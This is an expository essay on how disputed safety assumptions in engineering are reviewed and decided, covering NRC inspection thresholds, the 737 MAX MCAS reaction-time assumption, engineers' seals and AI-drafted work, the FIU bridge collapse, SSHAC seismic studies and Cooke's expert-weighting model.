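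Supporters of the higher threshold have a good case on consistency. The number of green findings used to differ markedly between the NRC's regions, and a green finding could mean either a harmless calculation error or equipment that didn't work. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* argues that better plant performance justifies less oversight. By the staff's count, the average number of performance indicators worse than green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. Inspectors' time is also limited, and debating trivial errors leaves them less of it for more serious problems.

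The argument against the new test is that small findings are often an early warning. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, points out that engineering inspections mostly produce findings of very low significance because they are meant to find out how close equipment is to failing. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, warns that an unknown share of problems will now appear only in the plants' own records, and cites a dissenting view from the staff. Both commissioners still voted for the new test.

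The NRC cut inspections at the same time. NRC (2026) estimates that baseline inspection hours will fall by 38%. The staff had proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, in place of a programme averaging 280. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the commissioners made it every three years, or about 58 hours a year. But they kept a separate team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, which the staff had wanted to fold into other work.

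The improvement in plant performance counts as evidence, but it came during years of heavier inspection and can't show what lighter inspection will do. The agency plans to assess the changes by December 2028. Its reports will by then contain fewer of the small problems that would help it judge the changes, although inspectors can still list noteworthy ones by their number in the plant's records.

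Actual impact seems a poor test for assumptions, because a wrong eight-hour figure has no impact until the flood happens. An inspector who could show that the tank was inadequate could still write it up, but one with good grounds for doubt and no proof would probably have to persuade headquarters that the loss of margin was substantial. The threshold may be sensible for deciding what to report about a running plant, but using it to choose what specialists examine would leave out many of the premises that most need examining.

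### Four seconds on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a new automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it too high relative to the airflow. A faulty sensor could trigger it by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would promptly recognise and counter the movement, so it rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the requirements for design, procedures and training would be. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

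Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to this condition within four seconds, according to the House Transportation Committee (2020). NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* reports that Indonesia's accident investigators put Boeing's assumption at three seconds. The two figures probably describe the same assumption, since ThePrint divides the four seconds into one to recognise the failure and three to react.

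The observed times were much longer. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the condition "catastrophic". According to the Indonesian report, the Lion Air crew that crashed and the crew that flew the same aircraft the day before each took about eight seconds to respond. The earlier crew, which landed safely, took three minutes and 40 seconds to stop MCAS.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the American accident investigator, the NTSB, gives flight data for the second crash. The first nose-down movement lasted nine seconds. The Ethiopian Airlines captain began to counter it with the trim switches about three seconds after it ended, or roughly twelve seconds after it began, although the captain may have been pulling on the control column before then.

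If the test pilot was right, the hazard rating would change at a reaction time somewhere between four and ten seconds. Fortune (2020) reported that on 1 November 2012 a Boeing employee wrote to a colleague that "the reaction time was long" and asked whether the risk rating should go up. The House committee found that Boeing did not properly address the concern or inform the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). CBS News reported that the ten-second result appeared in six internal reports over several years. Boeing re-evaluated the hazard in 2016, after extending MCAS to lower speeds, and kept the rating.

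Boeing tested pilots' responses on an easier problem than the accident crews faced. Its engineers made the simulator move the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled, but didn't simulate the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS. On the accident flights, the sensor also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first. Six hose drills in daylight and good weather also test people under easier conditions than they may face in an emergency.

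The assumption also followed accepted FAA certification standards, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, and Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots on all its models. A reviewer or software comparing the assessment with the guidance would have found nothing wrong. The test for novelty should have flagged the assumption, because Boeing was applying it to a function that most pilots didn't know existed.

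A specialist reviewing the question in 2012 might still have kept the four-second assumption, since one slow simulator run is weak evidence. But the obvious next step would have been to do more runs with ordinary airline pilots and all the alarms going off.

### How much the specialists can take on

Any referral rule has to fit the time specialists have, so the number of findings times the hours each one needs should not exceed the hours available. Suppose software produces ten findings in each of the uprate's 120 technical areas, and each finding needs two hours. The specialists would need 2,400 hours, but if each of the 17 branches can spare one specialist for 100 hours, they have only 1,700. They would probably either spend 85 minutes on each finding instead of two hours, or spend two hours on each of the early ones and have time only to glance at the late ones.

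Referral tests can bring the work within the hours specialists have available. If one in five of the 1,200 findings could change a conclusion, the specialists can spend six hours on each of those 240 and twelve minutes on each of the other 960, for a total of 1,632 hours.

The number of findings also depends on how the software is tuned. Di Miscio and Saracino (2026), in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, describe a tool at the chipmaker Nvidia that reviews software requirements for cars. They estimate that there are tens of millions of possible comparisons between documents, far more than people could make by hand. They want AI reviewers to over-report, on the principle that "nuisance is cheaper than silence". A false alarm requires one more look at something that may be fine, while a missed defect can surface late or compromise safety. They would reduce false alarms by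 methods such as having several models vote.

The argument is sound as long as someone has time for the extra review. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a set of documents contains 100 real flaws and specialists have 560 hours to deal with what the software reports.

| | Moderate tuning | Tuned to over-report |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported | 80 | 95 |
| False alarms | 200 | 1,900 |
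| Specialist time per report | 2 hours | 17 minutes |

If specialists recognise 90% of the real flaws when they have two hours for each report, they will find 72 with the moderately tuned tool. To find as many with the over-reporting tool, they would have to recognise 76% in 17 minutes each, while sorting through twenty false alarms for every real flaw. That may be realistic for a mislabelled valve, but it seems optimistic for an assumption about how a crew behaves in a flood.

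Over-reporting makes more sense if software and junior engineers screen the extra alerts before specialists see them. Software can rerun a calculation like the fuel tank's for every disputed input, and a junior engineer can clear up the misread tables. But this filter may make mistakes, and specialists won't notice a finding that never reaches them. In the uprate example, the specialists have 68 hours left over. They could spend 60 of them reviewing 30 of the 960 lesser findings, chosen at random, for two hours each. If two of the 30 matter, about 64 of the 960 probably do, and the filter needs fixing before anyone relies on it.

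## Who is qualified to decide, and who answers for the decision

An adjudicator of the eight-hour question needs competence in that exact question, independence from those who gain by the answer, and enough authority to ensure that the answer is followed. A plant owner can usually find several willing people with long careers and impressive titles, but a title doesn't guarantee any of these qualifications.

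### Competence, independence and authority

The dispute over the uprated plant's tank is about how long a short-handed crew needs to connect hoses at night in a flood. A hydrologist can calculate how deep the water on the road will be without knowing anything about crews. An NRC manager who trained as a reactor physicist is independent of the owner and may be able to delay the approval, but has no special knowledge of whether a tired crew needs eight hours or nine and a half. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2023), a template from the national council of American licensing boards, engineers may take on work only if education or experience qualifies them "in the specific technical fields" involved.

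The plant's operations manager probably knows more about the hoses than anyone. Suppose the manager has watched all six drills, knows which couplings stick and can order changes. The manager also proposed the eight-hour figure, and the company will earn more if it stands. Even an honest manager who planned the drills for daylight is unlikely to notice that daylight matters. NCEES's model rules require engineers to disclose conflicts of interest to their employer or client, but don't generally require them to stand aside. Disclosure adds little here because the employer already knows about the conflict and shares it.

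The members of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards are competent and independent, but they can only advise, and the NRC may license a reactor over their objections. If an engineer without the final say is overruled and this endangers the public, the model rules require the engineer to notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Some organisations give specialists the authority to decide, as NASA does with technical authorities who are independent of the project's management.

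Often no single person has all three qualities, because the people who know a plant best tend to work for it. The job can instead be split, with the operations manager giving evidence, an outside specialist in crew performance reaching a conclusion, and an NRC official adopting it. This works only if the official follows the specialist's conclusion or has technical reasons for departing from it. An official who departs from it simply because he or she prefers eight hours is deciding without competence.

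### What an engineer's seal certifies

In the United States and Canada, the law often requires a licensed engineer to seal engineering work, which makes that engineer answerable for it. The seal is an ink or digital stamp that identifies the engineer and goes on final drawings, calculations and reports. Many American engineers in manufacturing and aerospace never need a seal, because state laws exempt much of the work companies do on their own products.

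An engineer may seal only work that they did themselves or that others did under their responsible charge. In NCEES's model rules, responsible charge has four conditions, and the engineer must meet and document all of them:

- The client made the request to the engineer or the engineer's firm.
- The engineer supervised the preparation and had input before the work was complete.
- The engineer reviewed the final version.
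- The engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

Supervision is the hardest condition to meet with an AI draft. If a company's licensing department generates a 200-page analysis and hands it to an engineer at the end, even a careful reading doesn't count as supervision, because the engineer had no part in preparing it. An engineer who chooses the tool's sources, sets its instructions and corrects drafts along the way might well meet the condition, but the model rules don't address this.

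An engineer can sometimes take over finished work, for example when the original engineer is unavailable or a firm is adapting a standard design to a new site. The successor must perform all the professional services, including the calculations, the code research and any necessary changes, and be able to prove they did so. Only work such as drafting can be reused. The provision doesn't mention AI, but it shows how much work it can take to become answerable for somebody else's design. Some state rules are more lenient, and at least one lets an engineer seal work by another licensed engineer, or by someone exempt from licensing, after a thorough review and any corrections.

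The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* says engineers must control the data that goes into an AI tool and be "capable of reproducing the output independently" of any AI program. Reproducing the output may be impractical for a search through ten thousand documents. The requirement is sensible for the hose figure, since an engineer who couldn't have derived eight hours from the drill records shouldn't be sealing it, but an engineer who meets the requirement still may not have checked the figure.

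A seal is also no evidence that the engineer is independent. An engineer must be closely involved in a design to seal it properly, and so can't be its independent reviewer. A reviewer can seal the review report, but is then answerable for the review rather than the design, so an owner who wants both a sealed design and an independent review needs two engineers.

### An ethics ruling on AI-drafted plans

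The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on hypothetical cases, but these opinions are not law. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* concerns an experienced environmental engineer, "Engineer A", who has to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and must also design changes to groundwater equipment at the same site. The mentor who used to check A's drafts has retired.

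Engineer A uses an AI program to draft the report from the client's information and an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to prepare the plans. A checks the report thoroughly against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client remarks that the report reads as if two people wrote it, but is otherwise satisfied with it. The plans, however, contain misaligned dimensions and omit safety features that local regulations require.

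The ethics board found A's use of AI for the report partly ethical. A was competent and had checked the text thoroughly, but had shared the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations. The board accepted using AI for the plans, but found that A, who had reviewed them only "at a high level", had failed to maintain responsible charge, which was unethical. It found no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though it encouraged engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

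The discussion behind that last conclusion is less clear. The board says there that AI shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the code's rule on giving credit.

The board compares AI to an intern. An engineer should set the limits of the task, challenge the suggestions and understand the results, and AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's. The principle is sound, but the case is easy because the client found the mistakes. If the tool had happened to get everything right, A's glance at the plans would have been just as inadequate, but probably nobody would have complained.

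### What licensing bodies did in 2026

PEGNL, Newfoundland and Labrador's engineering regulator, took a stricter position on disclosure in May. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) tells engineers to disclose AI use to clients, regulators or other stakeholders whenever it materially influences the work. Engineers remain fully responsible for the result and can't blame software in disciplinary proceedings. They should also test a tool on problems with known answers, which neither the NSPE opinion nor North Carolina's guideline specifically requires. They must keep records of these checks because a committee will look for evidence of them if there is a complaint.

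| Source | How closely to check AI output | Telling the client |
|---|---|---|
| NSPE | At least as closely as human work | No general duty, but worth considering when AI plays a significant role |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Closely enough to be able to reproduce it without AI | Not covered |
| PEGNL | Independently, with extra human review for most language models | Required when AI materially influences the work |

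The weak point in PEGNL's guideline is that engineers may verify output "using traditional methods or professional judgment". Traditional methods include hand calculations, but professional judgement could mean reading the draft and finding it plausible, which is not much more than Engineer A did with the plans.

NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), the papers for the council's August meeting, lists 96 motions, and none of the motions has AI in its title. The education committee suggested AI and responsible charge as a training topic, and also suggested a databank of what each state allows. The law enforcement committee planned a webinar on AI, reviewed the rule on sealing, and recommended no change to the rule for now.

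That committee was mainly worried about forged seals, which turn up on work sold through freelance websites, and wanted to settle on better security measures before revising the rule. The council's president-elect warned that criminals are using AI to steal engineers' identities. Forgery is serious because a forged seal can mean that no engineer has seen the document. But better digital security would only prove who sealed a document, so it would not address Engineer A's case, in which the seal was genuine.

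Some board members and staff have discussed AI more directly in NCEES's newsletter, *Licensure Exchange*, though their views are not NCEES policy. In the June 2026 issue, Chantell Cornett of Arizona's board argued that investigators should ask whether AI was the right tool, used properly and under professional oversight, rather than whether the engineer used it. Cornett would start by using AI for scheduling and summaries before using it on anything that an engineer seals.

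*Sorting signal from noise* (Campbell, 2026) lists failures of supervision and misuse of seals among the cases boards should deal with immediately. In the same April issue, Monica Gilmore, who runs Mississippi's board, asked whether holding engineers accountable for what they seal is enough. It probably isn't for rare disasters, because boards mostly act on complaints, and a bad assumption about a flood may not lead to a complaint for thirty years.

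### Negligence and strict liability

Licensing boards can discipline an engineer, but courts decide who pays for the harm. Naser (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*, compares two engineers who produce identical steel connections for the same building. One uses machine learning for preliminary sizes, confirms them by hand where possible, sets conservative limits elsewhere and explains every departure from the software's suggestions. The other enters the building's details into a vendor's web portal, copies the results into the drawings, makes a few spot checks and cites the vendor's claim of 95% reliability in the project file.

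Naser argues that a court would treat the hand-checked design as a professional service and apply negligence law. The claimant would have to show that the engineer took less care than competent professionals normally take. The engineer who copied from the portal might appear only to have authenticated the vendor's product, a practice known as "plan stamping". That could allow a strict liability claim, in which the claimant must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, and the engineer's care is no defence. The vendor might become a co-defendant, and insurance for product claims has different terms from an engineer's usual cover.

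Naser is an engineer and cites no court decision that reached this result. American courts have generally judged engineers by negligence and reserved strict liability for sellers of products, so the argument seems stronger against the vendor. There is some precedent for treating technical information as a product, since federal appeals courts in the 1980s applied strict liability to a publisher of flight charts. A portal that thousands of engineers use resembles a published chart more than a consultation. The vendor's disclaimers may limit what the engineer can recover, but they usually don't bind a passer-by injured by the building.

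The distinction between negligence and strict liability may make little difference to the engineer who copied from the portal, because copying results with a few spot checks is probably negligent. It would matter more to an engineer who took reasonable care but missed a defect hidden in the vendor's software. That engineer might defeat a negligence claim and still lose under strict liability.

The two designs are identical, so Naser's distinction depends on the engineers' files. This gives engineers good reason to document their checks, but also to make them look more thorough than they were. A language model can write a convincing explanation for a design choice in seconds, so a court would need to find out whether the engineer did the hand calculations before the dispute began, and whether they could have changed the design.

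### The Florida International University bridge

On 15 March 2018, an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto the road below. The 950-ton span landed on eight cars, killing six people and injuring ten, according to Global Construction Review's *National Transportation Safety Board outlines probable cause of fatal Miami bridge collapse*. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had miscalculated both the load on a truss joint and the joint's strength. Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2019) reports that neither FIGG nor Louis Berger, the firm hired to review the design independently, recognised that the design underestimated the load on a key section of the bridge.

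The NTSB found that Louis Berger's inadequate review contributed to the collapse of a pedestrian bridge in Florida (agency summary reprinted in ISHN's *Multiple errors, inadequate peer review led to pedestrian bridge collapse in Florida*, 2019). The state's transport department had not qualified the firm for independent reviews of this kind.

The scope of the review was also too narrow. Louis Berger analysed the finished bridge but not the stages of construction or the joints, and the bridge failed at a joint during construction. Louis Berger's engineer told investigators that the firm had suggested analysing the joints, but that FIGG, the designer, had not agreed to the time and money. Louis Berger was a separate company, but FIGG had hired it and had a say in what it examined. Even a fully qualified firm with the same scope could have missed the problem at that joint.

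Cracks had appeared in the bridge before it fell. On the morning of the collapse, FIGG's engineer of record, the licensed engineer who answers for the design, met the contractor and representatives of the university, the inspection firm and the state transport department. FIGG presented its analysis and concluded that the cracks were not a safety concern. A crew then began tightening steel rods in the cracked part of the truss, as FIGG had planned. The bridge fell at about 1:46 p.m., according to the NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

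The engineer of record knew the design better than anyone else at the meeting, but had to judge whether FIGG's own work was failing. The NTSB faulted the engineer for missing the significance of the cracks and for not getting an independent review of the plan to deal with them. It also faulted the contractor, the inspection firm, the university, the state and FIGG for not stopping work and closing the road. Some of these parties had no stake in defending the design, but they still left the technical judgement to FIGG. Five of the agency's eleven recommendations went to the state transport department, according to AASHTO Journal's *NTSB*.

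An independent bridge specialist might have been hard to find by lunchtime, but the people at the meeting could have closed the road without one while somebody worked out why the bridge was cracking. Closing a road on a false alarm causes a traffic jam, so it makes sense to give far more people the authority to stop work than to approve it.

### One signature and several disciplines

The hose time depends on hydrology, crew performance, pump design and the heat from the reactor. Nobody is likely to be an expert in all four, so anyone who signs the whole analysis alone must rely partly on other people's judgement. This is a fair objection to making one specialist answer for the decision.

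Licensing rules let engineers divide the certification of a project. Under NSPE's ethics code, one engineer may coordinate a project and seal all its documents, provided that the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment sign and seal their own parts. The Texas Administrative Code requires a note on any document sealed by several engineers, describing the work each had under responsible charge. In some states, an engineer who doesn't limit a seal in this way is responsible for everything in the document.

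Dividing the work among specialists can leave some questions unassigned. A hydrologist might certify that the road will be under 60 centimetres of water, and a mechanical engineer might certify that a crew can connect the hoses within eight hours of reaching them. Both could be right even if no one has checked whether the crew can get through the water. The coordinator should treat that question as a separate part of the analysis and name someone to answer for it.

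A panel is better suited to assumptions that cross several fields, because its members can question one another before anyone signs. But it takes more time, and members may approve conclusions outside their own field because a colleague sounds confident. The report should name the member responsible for each judgement, and one official should still have to accept or reject the result. For the hose time, a hydrologist, a specialist in crew performance and someone who has led an emergency crew would probably be enough.

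## How experts settle a disputed number or model

A hydrologist, a crew specialist and a former emergency leader could argue for weeks about whether the hoses take eight hours or nine and a half. Before they start, someone should check whether the owner and the reviewer disagree about the same thing, and whether a cheap test would settle the question.

### Rewording, testing and bounding

The owner's eight hours and the reviewer's nine and a half could both be right if the owner is describing a full crew on an ordinary day and the reviewer a short-handed crew on a very bad night. A better question would be how long the minimum night shift needs, counting from the loss of normal cooling, with 60 centimetres of water on the road. The question should also specify whether that time must be enough on half of such nights or on nineteen out of twenty.

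In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) recommend describing a thought experiment, a measurement that would be possible in principle but not in practice. They report that writing clear questions takes more time and effort than anything else in most expert studies.

Each side should then say, before anyone collects evidence, what result would change its mind. The plant fails if the hoses take longer than eight and a half hours, so one night drill that took ten hours would probably settle the matter in the reviewer's favour. A drill that took seven would help the owner much less, because a crew that misses the limit on one night in four would still pass six drills in a row about 18% of the time. To be 95% confident that the crew succeeds on at least nineteen nights in twenty, the plant would need 59 drills without a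 failure.

Another option is bounding, which means adopting a value so pessimistic that both sides accept it as the worst case. If the design still passes, the dispute is over, because nobody needs to know the true value. If the bound is nine and a half hours, the tank would have to last ten. The owner could achieve that by adding roughly a tenth more water, or by accepting a power of about 3,060 megawatts, which gives only a fifth of the planned increase. A bigger tank might well cost less than continuing the dispute. But nine and a half hours is only the reviewer's estimate, and the crew will take longer than either side expects if they can't get through the flood at all.

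A cautious figure can also hide a dispute. Suppose the owner accepts nine and a half hours and enlarges the tank. A year later, one manager cancels the night drills because the hose time is "conservative", and another uses the same spare time to justify keeping a slow pump. Both decisions rely on the same margin, and still nobody knows how long the crew takes.

Caution about one risk can increase another. If operators plan for a slow crew, they may send people out into moving water on nights when normal cooling would have kept working. American regulators have long required reactor owners to assume that a large pipe break and a loss of outside power happen together. Emergency diesel generators therefore had to start from cold in about ten seconds, and frequent tests of these cold, fast starts wore down the engines. In 1984 the NRC urged owners to run fewer of these tests.

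### The SSHAC process for earthquakes

Engineers want to know how hard the ground might shake in an earthquake with a yearly chance of one in ten thousand. Instruments have recorded earthquakes for little more than a century, and nobody can stage a large one as a test. Seismologists therefore rely on models of where earthquakes start, how often they occur and how the shaking fades with distance, and competent seismologists choose different models. In the 1980s, two major studies of nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results.

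The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and EPRI responded by sponsoring the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose process has guided seismic hazard studies since 1997. The current guidance is the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, from 2018. A SSHAC study aims to represent the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits.

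The work has two main phases, evaluation and integration. During evaluation, a technical integration team collects the relevant data, models and methods and assesses their quality. During integration, the team builds its own model, usually as a logic tree. Each fork in the tree is a disputed choice, such as the largest earthquake a fault can produce, and each branch is a defensible answer with a weight. The phases overlap somewhat, but starting with evaluation makes it harder for the team to pick a model and then look for evidence to support it.

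The participants have separate roles:

- A proponent argues for a particular model and defends it against questions.
- A resource expert presents data impartially, including its flaws.
- An evaluator belongs to the integration team, questions the proponents and resource experts, and has to judge every model impartially.
- A participatory reviewer follows the project from its plan onwards, so that the team hears objections while it can still act on them.

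An evaluator may act as a proponent for one session if everyone present knows it, but must then go back to being impartial. Some experts who did this ended up recommending against their own models. Reviewers judge whether the team considered the evidence and justified its choices, and should not object merely because they would have chosen different weights. The study is complete when they confirm in a closure letter that the team has done both.

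The process also includes precautions against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number already heard. Analysts show the team early results as ratios to a base case, so that nobody sees the actual level of shaking. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises teams not to write up their preliminary models in detail, because experts who have put a lot of work into a document become reluctant to change it. A panel estimating the hose time would also do better not to know that the pass mark is eight and a half hours, since that number could anchor its estimate.

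All four SSHAC levels include both phases and participatory review. The higher levels involve more people and more argument.

| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about two | Little or none | About two |
| 2 | A small team | Individual meetings, calls or emails | Two or more |
| 3 | Teams of five or more | Workshops where proponents face questions | About four to seven |
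| 4 | Five to ten experts, or four to six small teams, each with its own logic tree | The same workshops | About four to seven |

At Level 4, a facilitator combines the separate logic trees, often with equal weights. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reassuring, and the cost rises most between Levels 2 and 3. By 2018, every American nuclear plant's earthquake assessment was based on a Level 3 study. A Level 3 study would be excessive for a hose, but one meeting between a neutral evaluator and a proponent of each figure would cost very little.

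SSHAC teams don't have to agree on a single answer. This matters in the hose dispute because a modest change of opinion can reverse a decision based on an average. Suppose evaluators give the owner's figure of eight hours a weight of 70% and the reviewer's figure of nine and a half hours a weight of 30%. The average is 8.45 hours, which just passes. With weights of 60% and 40%, it is 8.6 hours, which fails. Using only the average also leaves out the 30% or 40% chance that the crew will take too long.

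Teams must leave models they consider indefensible out of the range, even if giving them a tiny weight would look more inclusive. Making the range too narrow is also a common mistake, because people underestimate their own uncertainty. A team that considers only published models may miss part of the range.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the right range, and points out that such a test would make the study unnecessary. Confidence in the result comes from following the process and from the reviewers' endorsement. This is a weakness in a small field, where the proponents, evaluators and reviewers may all have learned the same mistaken idea. In that case, even a thorough SSHAC study could produce a range that is too narrow.

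### Scoring experts with Cooke's classical model

Unlike SSHAC, the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, measures how good each expert is at estimating. The analyst asks the experts "seed questions" from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't. For the hose dispute, a seed question might be how long a crew at another plant took in a drill whose log the expert hasn't seen.

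For each question, the expert gives a low figure, a median and a high figure. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the median and a 95% chance that it is below the high figure. These figures create four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values should fall in the respective intervals.

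| | Below the low figure | Low figure to median | Median to high figure | Above the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Expert A | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Expert B | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 |

To score an expert, the analyst multiplies each observed count by the natural logarithm of observed over expected, adds up the results and doubles the total:

Expert A: 2 × [5 ln(5/1) + 6 ln(6/9) + 5 ln(5/9) + 4 ln(4/1)] ≈ 16.4

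Expert B: 2 × [1 ln(1/1) + 8 ln(8/9) + 10 ln(10/9) + 1 ln(1/1)] ≈ 0.2

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least as large as the one observed. It comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals. Expert A scores about 0.001 and Expert B about 0.97. A is badly overconfident, since nine of the 20 true answers fell outside A's intervals when only two should have.

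An expert could be well calibrated but give intervals too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score. For each of the four intervals, the analyst takes its probability *p* and the share *r* of the plausible range that it covers, and calculates *p* × ln(*p*/*r*). The analyst adds the four results for each question, then averages the sums over all the questions. The plausible range covers every expert's figures and the true answer, plus 10% at each end. If it runs from 4 to 14 hours, an expert who answers 6, 8 and 10 scores 0.56 on that question, and one who answers 7, 8 and 9, whose outer figures are half as far apart, scores 1.15.

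Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Even if Expert A were twice as informative as Expert B, A would get only about 0.2% of the weight. In the standard version, experts below a calibration cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions.

The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their low and high figures is easier, but it can produce nonsense. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the endpoints gives an interval from 5 to 6, where both experts think the value is very unlikely to lie.

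Calibration scores are easy to over-interpret. A perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1. Two such experts could score 0.9 and 0.1 by luck, and one would get nine times the weight of the other. A score of 0.001 is good evidence that an expert is overconfident, but the difference between 0.5 and 0.97 means very little.

### Whether the weights beat a plain average

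An alternative is to give every expert the same weight, which requires no seed questions. In early comparisons, Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, those comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. They also scored the forecasts by calibration times information, the same formula used to set the weights.

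A fairer test uses questions that played no part in setting the weights. Robert Clemen did this by leaving out one seed question at a time. Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses by Lin and Cheng gave conflicting results. Colson and Cooke (2017) reply in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. In their example, two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often, so the experts deserve equal weight. Leaving out one tail, however, gives the expert who favours heads four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast then gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%.

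Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, repeating this for every possible split. Cooke's weights performed better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and the weights performed better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of such a result would be about one in five million.

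That is strong evidence that Cooke's weights do better on the method's own measure, but the advantage comes from narrower ranges. Equal weights were better calibrated on the test questions, with an average score of 0.54 compared with 0.43 for Cooke's weights. A business forecaster might accept slightly less reliability for a much narrower range, but a reactor reviewer, who worries most about the rare cases when the crew takes far too long, might reasonably prefer the wider one.

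Much of the gain also seems to come simply from asking experts how uncertain they are. Cooke and colleagues compared single best estimates with the true answers. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. The errors from equal weights were therefore only about 13% larger than those from performance weights, and the comparison tested the performance weights on the same questions used to set them.

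Some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, and equal weights ignore this. Cooke and colleagues tested another objection, that differences in experts' scores may mostly reflect luck, such as a bad day or an awkward set of questions. They shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would have produced two or three such results. The researchers estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

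### Few experts and related questions

Cooke's Classical Model often gives almost all the weight to one or two experts. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports that 75% of the 453 experts in 45 published studies had calibration scores below 0.05. An owner who convenes eight specialists and then uses the opinion of one may find the result hard to defend, especially if a slightly different set of questions would have picked somebody else. When Cooke and colleagues left out different sets of three of the 16 questions in a study of ice sheets, seven of the 20 experts had all the weight in some cases and none in others.

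Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their tests support the general method but can't validate any particular set of weights. They also found that performance weights did best relative to equal weights in studies where one expert got all the weight. Those studies probably had one outstanding expert. Dropping the cut-off is a possible compromise. In Calleo's simulations, performance weights without a cut-off reduced errors on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights, while the standard version with a cut-off gained little or nothing.

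The choice of seed questions is a more serious problem. Good scores on questions about pump failures are weak evidence that an expert can judge how tired people perform in the dark. Questions can also be too closely related. If ten of them concern drills at different plants during the same severe winter, one surprise about the weather could make a good expert wrong on all ten. The usual calibration score treats these as ten separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations with related questions, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should. Calleo also estimates that the 18 to 21 questions used in three real studies carried about as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

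Calleo offers a correction that, in a study of terrorism, raised one expert's score from 0.015 to 0.079, enough to avoid dismissal. In another study, on political violence, the panel as a whole was still judged poorly calibrated after the correction. In the simulations, the corrected weights forecast no better than the originals, and sometimes slightly worse, so the correction is most useful for deciding whether to dismiss an expert as badly calibrated.

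Much of the favourable evidence for the Classical Model comes from Cooke and close collaborators. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding". It seems worth the effort for a major question with a dozen experts and plenty of measurements. For three people estimating one hose time, equal weights are probably good enough, as long as each person gives a range.

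### Language models as members of the panel

Specialists are scarce and expensive, so researchers have begun using language models in the same procedures. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the experts in a Delphi study, where participants give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise, with AI agents. The paper tested the agents on three benchmarks and three reproductions of earlier expert studies, and found their estimates accurate, well calibrated and responsive to new evidence.

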